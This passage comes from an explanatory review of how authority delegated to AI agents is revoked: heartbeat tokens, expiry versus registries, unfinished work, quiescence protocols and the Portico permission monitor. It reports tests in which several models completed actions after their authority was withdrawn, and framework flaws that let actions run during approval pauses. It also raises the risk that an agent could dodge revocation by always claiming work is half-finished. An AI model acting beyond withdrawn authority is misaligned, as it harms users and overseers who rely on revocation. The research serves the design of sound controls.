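4. The service refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old.

The service needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it stored earlier. The operator revokes the children's access by shutting down the parent, and nobody has to notify the service or find the children.

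The longest wait is the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus any clock error. With accurate clocks, that is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds. The extra ten seconds are there because the service measures age in whole ten-second periods.

Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds against this limit of 40 seconds, and 7.8 seconds against a limit of eight with faster heartbeats. In one test with three levels of agents, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated limit of eight. Deochake counts the test as passed without explaining the excess, which may come from how the test measured time.

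A further test used five worker agents running GPT-4o-mini. After their parent stopped, the workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more calls during the 44.7-second measurement. The workers that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the difference in total calls comes almost entirely from how long each group could keep making them.

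Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, calculated by dividing a one-hour token lifetime by the 40-second exposure with heartbeats. The hour was not measured, and many issuers use shorter-lived tokens. Compared with five-minute tokens, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. Tokens that lasted 40 seconds would limit exposure as much as heartbeats do, but a parent with 1,000 children would have to sign 25 tokens a second instead of one heartbeat every ten seconds.

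The 40-second limit depends on several assumptions:

- **The clocks agree.** When the service's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the measured wait grew to 70 seconds. A fast clock causes the service to refuse legitimate agents.
- **Nobody has copied the parent's heartbeat key.** A thief with that key can keep producing heartbeats after the operator shuts the parent down. Somebody then has to tell every service to stop trusting the key, so Deochake assumes that secure hardware protects it.
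- **The parent hasn't signed heartbeats in advance.** Doing so keeps children working through a planned disconnection, but the children can also use those heartbeats after a shutdown.

Heartbeats also have to keep arriving, or legitimate agents stop after about 40 seconds. Deochake simulated 100 child agents and found that losing 10% of heartbeats caused services to refuse 0.15% of legitimate requests. That rate seems tolerable if each loss is independent, as the simulation assumed, but a real network failure would probably block many heartbeats in a row.

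Stopping one child while its siblings keep working looks less secure. The parent stops sending heartbeats to that child, and the child's last one goes stale. But all the children receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded child can use a sibling's copy. In one of Deochake's suggested delivery methods, the agents even forward heartbeats to one another.

The published verification steps also check only the direct parent's heartbeat. If A stops but C's parent, B, keeps producing heartbeats, those steps would let C continue. To prevent this, the service would have to check a heartbeat from every ancestor, or B would have to shut itself down. The test software evidently handles this somehow, since stopping the root of a 49-agent hierarchy cut off the other 48 agents within 16 seconds.

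Deochake also points out that the 40 seconds begin only when the operator shuts the parent down, so total exposure includes the time to notice a problem. In the Drift thefts, 12 days passed between the first known theft and the revocation. An operator in that position would gain much more from faster detection than from cutting a five-minute wait to 40 seconds.

### Whether short lifetimes can replace registries

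Niyikiza and Prakash both rely on short lifetimes instead of a registry, as some older systems do. In a mailing-list post, *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II*, Williams (2010) observed that Kerberos, a login system for organisations' networks, has no revocation and relies instead on tickets that expire quickly. Williams was replying to Ben Laurie, who had said much the same of DNSSEC, the system that signs the internet's address records, but was nervous about having no revocation at all.

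Williams also compared Kerberos tickets to the answers from a certificate status service. Both are signed statements that somebody's access was valid recently. The choice between short lifetimes and a registry is therefore partly a choice of whether the agent or AirOne fetches that statement.

*Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (Rivest, 1998) is the best-known case against registries. Rivest argues that whoever accepts a certificate should decide how recent the evidence must be, because that party bears the risk of a wrong decision. An electronic badge reader at the door of a sensitive room might require proof of employment that is at most a day old, which a list published weekly can't provide. The holder should supply the evidence instead, he says, most simply as a newly issued certificate. A busy service then doesn't have to search for lists.

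Rivest proposes that each certificate carry a start date and two later dates. The issuer guarantees the certificate until the first of these. Between the first and the second, it is probably still good, but a careful service might ask for a newer one. Nobody should accept it after the second. For example, A's token could be guaranteed until 10:05 and probably good until 14:00. AirOne could then answer a flight search at noon with the token A already has, but demand a new one before taking a payment.

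In *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) separate the assumptions behind Rivest's arguments from the inherent features of revocation lists, and compare the needs of three environments. The distinction matters for the badge reader, whose problem is the weekly schedule the company chose. A list published every five minutes would easily be enough.

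Rivest's rule about who decides doesn't fully fit agents either, because when AirOne accepts a payment from a revoked agent, the user bears the loss unless AirOne has to refund it. The user should be able to use the root token to set a maximum age that no later agent can raise, and AirOne could apply a stricter one.

Stolen keys are the hardest case for short lifetimes. A thief with A's key can request renewals just as A would, and the issuer will grant them until somebody reports the theft. The issuer then has to keep a record of the report. Rivest has a separate scheme for stolen keys, in which the owner publishes a note, signed with the stolen key, declaring the key invalid. Special agencies collect these notes and issue certificates confirming that nobody has reported a given key, so even this proposal keeps a record of withdrawn keys. Short lifetimes also leave the registry in place,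 but only the issuer has to read it.

Expiry has an advantage over revocation because enforcement points often don't read registries, but any that check tokens at all will almost certainly check their expiry. *Let's Revoke*, by Smith, Dickinson and Seamons, reports that web software often ignores revocation because of problems with scale, privacy and infrastructure. But Mozilla, which develops Firefox, maintains that revocation is still important after the industry shortened certificate lifetimes, because without it a thief can use a stolen certificate until it expires.

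Much of the dispute depends on timing, because a registry helps only if its entry reaches AirOne before the token expires. If AirOne downloads a list every five minutes, listing C's five-minute payment token does almost nothing, but listing A's four-hour token could block it for most of those four hours. A registry seems well worth having for tokens that last much longer than its delay, and unnecessary for those that last about as long.

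### Tasks that run for days

Suppose the user asks A to watch fares for six days and buy a ticket if the price falls below $400. To hold a valid token the whole time, A would need 1,728 five-minute tokens or 144 one-hour tokens. But if A checks fares only twice a day, it can request a new token for each check and needs only 12. The issuer then keeps a record of the six-day permission, and the user can cancel it there at any time.

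This arrangement is less convenient when A has engaged other agents. If B monitors one airline continuously, it needs a new token whenever A's expires, and A has to be running to create that token. If A shuts down overnight, B stops too. A longer-lived token would keep B working, but AirOne would have to check a registry to learn that the user had cancelled.

The two methods can be combined. A and B could hold six-day tokens that permit only searches, and AirOne would check these tokens against a daily list. To buy the ticket, A would request a payment token that lasts five minutes. Every payment would then depend on a recent decision by the issuer, while the thousands of searches would not. But if the issuer is down when A requests the payment token, the user could miss the fare.

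The issuer may also keep renewing A's token automatically after the user no longer wants the ticket, because nobody has cancelled. For example, the user may have booked a train on the second day and forgotten about A. The six-day permission therefore needs its own end date, and for an expensive purchase the issuer could ask the user to confirm before it creates the payment token.

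## Work already under way when authority is withdrawn

Revocation, expiry and stale heartbeats all cause an enforcement point to refuse an agent's next request. They don't affect requests the enforcement point has already accepted, some of which may take hours to finish.

Suppose A has also given C a token to book one room at HotelPlus for up to $300. At 10:40, C reserves a room for $280, and HotelPlus stores the card details and schedules the charge for midnight. At 10:45, the user cancels the trip and A revokes C's token. Even if HotelPlus reads the revocation immediately and refuses everything else C sends, its billing software will still charge the card at midnight, because it works through a list of reservations and doesn't check C's token. The root token's expiry at 14:00, ten hours before the charge, wouldn't have prevented it either.

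Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a preprint, call anything that keeps authority alive in this way a carrier. The scheduled charge is one. C might also have left behind:

- a message in RailCo's queue, which another program will act on later
- a fare alert that buys a ticket automatically when the price drops
- a login session that HotelPlus opened when C first presented its token, and no longer checks against that token

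### Six meanings of "stopped"

| What has happened | In the hotel example | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has sent a cancellation request | A asks HotelPlus's booking agent to stop | The request may arrive too late |
| The receiver has acknowledged it | The booking agent replies that it is cancelling | The billing software may charge the card anyway |
| A process has exited | C's program has shut down | HotelPlus can finish the work C gave it |
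| Somebody has revoked a token | HotelPlus refuses new requests under C's token | The midnight charge, and anything C can do with another credential |
| No further effects can occur | HotelPlus has deleted the scheduled charge, and nothing else is pending | Nothing new, but C's $420 payment to AirOne stands |
| Somebody has undone the past effects | AirOne has refunded the $420 | AirOne still has the passenger's details |

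Cancelling work and revoking authority are separate actions. If A only cancels the reservation, C can use its token to make another. If A only revokes the token, the reservation goes ahead. A user who wants neither outcome has to do both, then check whether anything is left.

Two protocols that agents use for long tasks do not guarantee that the underlying work has stopped after a cancellation. According to Zhu and Wang, the draft Tasks extension of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, treats cancellation as a change to a task's recorded state that takes effect eventually. Version 1.0.0 of Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to give one another tasks, specifies an attempt to cancel. This limit seems reasonable, because a remote service may have passed the point where it can stop, but it makes an acknowledgement of cancellation weak evidence that the work has stopped.

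The software running an agent may keep going after a stop command. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six common frameworks for building agents, using small programs with no language model so that the results depended only on the framework. Five of the six can pause an action until a person approves it. In all five, a second action in the same step could run during the pause, so rejecting the request came too late to prevent that second action. Khan also found tools that kept running after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. One framework avoided the timeout problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt.

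When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, an action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise, so it may be uncommon in everyday use. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds each action until somebody decides whether to allow it. In the tests, the gate blocked every violation as long as every action passed through it.

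### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that one root grant can no longer cause anything new. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. It concerns a single grant, so other work can continue under other grants. The protocol has four main parts:

1. **Closing the root.** The issuer records permanently that the grant has ended, and then refuses to create, renew or widen any authority under it. The same record fixes which services to check and which messages are in transit.
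2. **A barrier at each provider.** Each provider, such as HotelPlus, adds a barrier to its own log and refuses any later action under the old grant. For each relevant action it accepted before the barrier, it issues a signed receipt.
3. **Accounting for messages.** Every message between providers has a unique identifier, one record of its sending and one record of its outcome, which may be acceptance, refusal at a barrier or expiry.
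4. **Moving shared work.** Work that another valid grant also supports can continue if it switches to that grant in one indivisible step. The switch can't change the operation or widen its effects.

Closing the root at the issuer isn't enough alone, because HotelPlus may still accept an action before it installs its barrier. Zhu and Wang classify each action by whether it came before or after the barrier in that provider's own log, so the two events don't have to be simultaneous and there is no need to compare clocks at different companies.

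The message records matter when one provider passes work to another. Suppose AirOne also sells rooms and forwards C's booking to HotelPlus. AirOne can truthfully report that it has nothing left to do, and HotelPlus that nothing has arrived, while the booking waits in a queue between them. Counting messages sent and received could also mislead, because a duplicate of one message could hide the loss of another, so the protocol matches each identifier separately.

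An independent verifier combines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** means that every listed provider has its barrier, every message has an outcome, and all the old grant's remaining work has either ended or moved to another grant.
- **Not quiescent** means that the verifier has found a specific problem, such as a pending job.
- **Indeterminate** means that it has found no specific problem but lacks some of the evidence.

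A timeout never turns either of the last two into the first.

Whether the protocol prevents the midnight charge depends on when HotelPlus makes its last authorization decision. If the billing software has to request authorization again at midnight, the barrier stops the charge. If HotelPlus made its final decision at 10:40, the charge only settles an action it accepted before the barrier. The verifier could then return "quiescent" at 11:00 with $280 still due to leave the user's account that night. HotelPlus's receipt would at least record the commitment. But the verdict doesn't guarantee that nothing more will happen, and Zhu and Wang state explicitly that it doesn't cover undoing earlier commitments.

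The protocol also assumes that the issuer approves every re-delegation. This isn't true of offline chains like Niyikiza's, where A can create a child token after the issuer has closed the root. Barriers could still refuse that token because its chain leads back to the closed root, but the issuer couldn't compile a complete list of agents and messages when it closed the root.

### What the 17 cases test

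Zhu and Wang built the protocol and ran 17 cases, specifying the outcomes in advance. Seven tested a late effect. In the five main runs, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation request and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation request only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Also closed the root, without a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
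| Also closed the root and installed a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Restarted the system after installing the barrier | 1 | Refused |
| Used a process that had loaded its data before the root closed | 1 | Refused |

The other ten cases included a message in transit, a missing barrier and shared work that switched grants. All 17 cases produced the expected outcomes. The system returned six quiescent verdicts, three not quiescent and two indeterminate. The remaining six cases tested something other than a verdict.

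Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate program to check the records. To test it, they altered the records in 44 ways, for example by changing the order so that a message was sent after the root had closed. They recomputed all the hashes each time so that the change wouldn't show up as a simple mismatch. The program rejected all 44 altered versions.

These tests isolate the barrier's effect well, since the same late action succeeded without it and failed with it. But no outside provider took part. The protected actions were harmless records on one computer, and labels such as "remote task" represented types of service but weren't connected to any. The results are evidence that the program follows its own rules, but not that HotelPlus could list all its pending work or install a barrier that blocks late actions by its billing software.

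The protocol can't return a positive verdict for a provider it can't inspect or control. Suppose HotelPlus offers no way to list pending work and no barrier. There may be nothing pending, or a delayed job may be set to charge the card at midnight. If both cases look the same from outside, a verifier that returns "quiescent" in the first will also return it in the second, where it is false. No analysis can tell the two apart, so the only safe verdict is "indeterminate". A user who tried the protocol with ordinary travel companies today would probably get that verdict almost every time.

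### Checking authority when an effect becomes final

Alternatively, the provider can check authority again when it makes a change permanent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes this because an agent often reads an approval, prepares a request and submits it later. The preprint describes 17 security advisories from three agent products, and the flaws have all since been fixed. In five, an approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered.

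Under the proposed rule, the provider must have at least one justification that meets every applicable condition:

- The grant is still live.
- The facts it depended on are still current.
- Any earlier steps it required are complete.
- It covers this exact action.
- The route by which the request arrived is still permitted.

The same justification has to meet every condition. Suppose the user approves a $420 fare on AirOne's terms. AirOne then changes the terms, and the user approves the new ones but soon withdraws that second approval. If software checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval matches the current terms, the first approval passes one check and the second passes the other. The software would then allow the payment, although no live approval covers the fare on the current terms.

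The service must also check authority and make the change in one indivisible step. On three small services, each defence was tested on 12 actions that should have been refused. With no check, all 12 succeeded. With a separate check just before the action, nine succeeded, including every case in which authority ended between the check and the action. When the service did both in one step, none succeeded, and it still allowed all 12 legitimate actions.

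Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop by themselves. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held. In each run, something then happened that removed the agent's authority. The table shows in how many runs the agent finished the task with an unauthorised action.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
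| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing they could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead eight times. The comparison with the second column is more useful. Telling an agent about a revocation helps a great deal. A tool for looking up revocations helps only if the agent uses it, and GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Even a notice can't help if the revocation comes after the agent's last look, so the provider still has to check.

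Checking the approval and making the booking in one indivisible step is harder when the issuer holds the approval and HotelPlus holds the booking, because HotelPlus can't lock the issuer's records. In the preprint's design, the issuer creates a single-use permit for the exact action, and HotelPlus uses it up as it makes the booking. An unused permit stays valid until it expires, even if the user revokes the original grant first. This adds a short delay before revocation takes effect, of up to the permit's lifetime plus an allowance for clock error.

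Making a permit's lifetime too short also causes failures. With an overloaded client program, almost no operations finished within 100 milliseconds, while 95.5% did in a better setup. With a one-second lifetime, at least 98% finished in both setups, as long as they weren't competing to change the same record. The whole process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and the proposed checker added less than one millisecond on average compared with a simpler one. The tests of revoking a grant during a permit's lifetime used simulated time, so they don't show how real services would behave.

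A final check at midnight would block the hotel charge after the 10:45 revocation. But every token in the chain expires by 14:00, so the check would also block the charge for a trip that nobody had cancelled. To avoid this, the user would need to give HotelPlus a separate grant for one $280 charge that lasts past midnight. HotelPlus might object because it has kept the room off the market since 10:40. It could reasonably treat 10:40 as the moment of commitment and offer a cancellation deadline instead.

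Zhu and Wang consider this kind of check a natural way for a provider to implement its barrier. It is probably the better place to start, because HotelPlus can adopt it for its own bookings without waiting for AirOne and RailCo, although only the larger protocol can establish that no work remains at any provider.

### Closing authority after each part of a task

A system can leave less unfinished work exposed by ending authority as soon as part of a task is complete. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests this with coding agents. Its monitor, Portico, gives an agent a temporary handle for a specific resource, such as a file it may edit. When a trusted event occurs, such as the tests passing, Portico removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and refuses any later attempt to use it. The agent can't close or extend the permission just by claiming to have finished.

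The preprint compares Portico with an otherwise identical system that never withdraws a handle. Both completed the same ten tasks. Portico then refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other system allowed all ten. Portico also blocked all six scripted attempts to write through an old handle, and the other system allowed all six. These results follow from the design, since the systems differed only in withdrawal, but they confirm that withdrawing a handle removes access the agent would otherwise keep.

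Portico's tests handled requests one at a time, so they didn't cover actions already in progress when a permission is closed. If a system handles several requests at once, Santos-Grueiro requires it to recheck the handle immediately before each action takes effect. Without this check, closing a permission blocks only new requests.

Closing permissions early can also leave tasks unfinished. In a further set of runs on real software projects, Portico stayed within the task's rules in all 42 runs but completed only 31 of the tasks, while the version without withdrawal completed all 42. Some permissions closed too soon, and the agent sometimes had no approved way to get another or didn't ask for one. In a separate set of 14 tasks on real projects, however, both versions completed every task without breaking the rules.

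### When stopping halfway is worse

Stopping a coding task partway may do little harm, but stopping some transactions partway is worse than either finishing them or never starting. Suppose the user asks A to swap a train ticket for a flight. A cancels the train ticket, but the revocation arrives before C can pay AirOne, so the user has neither a train seat nor a flight.

A single company can avoid this by making both changes in one indivisible step, as AirOne might when exchanging one of its own tickets for another. RailCo and AirOne can't easily do that together. The usual alternative is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as requesting a refund. Zhu and Wang cite sagas, a 1987 design for long database transactions in which programmers specify the compensating actions. Revoking authority doesn't automatically trigger compensating actions.

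Compensation also requires authority. If C can manage the hotel reservation only through its token, then once that token is revoked, C can no longer cancel the room. A could keep the token active until C has cancelled the room, but that would be dangerous if an attacker controls C. It would be safer to revoke C's token and give a different agent a new one that only allows it to cancel that reservation. The user should do this before midnight, since a refund may take days and carry a fee.

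A revocation policy should therefore specify what happens to unfinished work, and the right answer depends on the reason for the revocation. For the trip, it might look like this:

| Reason | Unfinished work | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| The user no longer wants the trip | Start no new purchases, but finish a swap if stopping would leave the user worse off | A cancels whatever is refundable |
| The spending limit was too high | Finish purchases that fit the new limit | A reviews anything above it |
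| An attacker controls C | Stop immediately, even halfway through a swap | The user or another agent checks each booking first |

Somebody has to write these instructions before the revocation, because agents don't reliably find a permitted way to continue. In the service tests from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, 42 of the runs with a protected service could still have finished legitimately after the change. GPT-5.6 Sol finished legitimately in 30 of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. The agents did better in a coding test whose instructions named a fallback. After the service blocked them from publishing their work to the live site, the three strongest models published it to a separately approved test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

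An exception for finishing work should also be narrow. It should specify the remaining step, the maximum amount and a deadline, and C shouldn't be able to decide for itself that a transaction is half-finished. Otherwise an agent could avoid revocation by always having something left to complete.

No compensating action can retrieve copied data. If C has sent the passenger's passport number to AirOne, a refund doesn't remove it from AirOne's records. Under Portico, whatever the agent has already read stays in the model's context, so the agent may still be able to repeat a file's contents after losing access to it. In the Drift thefts, revoking the tokens stopped the thief from using them again but didn't recover the customer records.

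The policy can require each agent and company to delete data it no longer needs, though the user may have no way to verify the deletion. The user can replace some secrets, such as a password or card number, but cannot undo A's disclosure of a medical appointment to a flight-search service, so the limit on that disclosure has to be in place before A reads the calendar.
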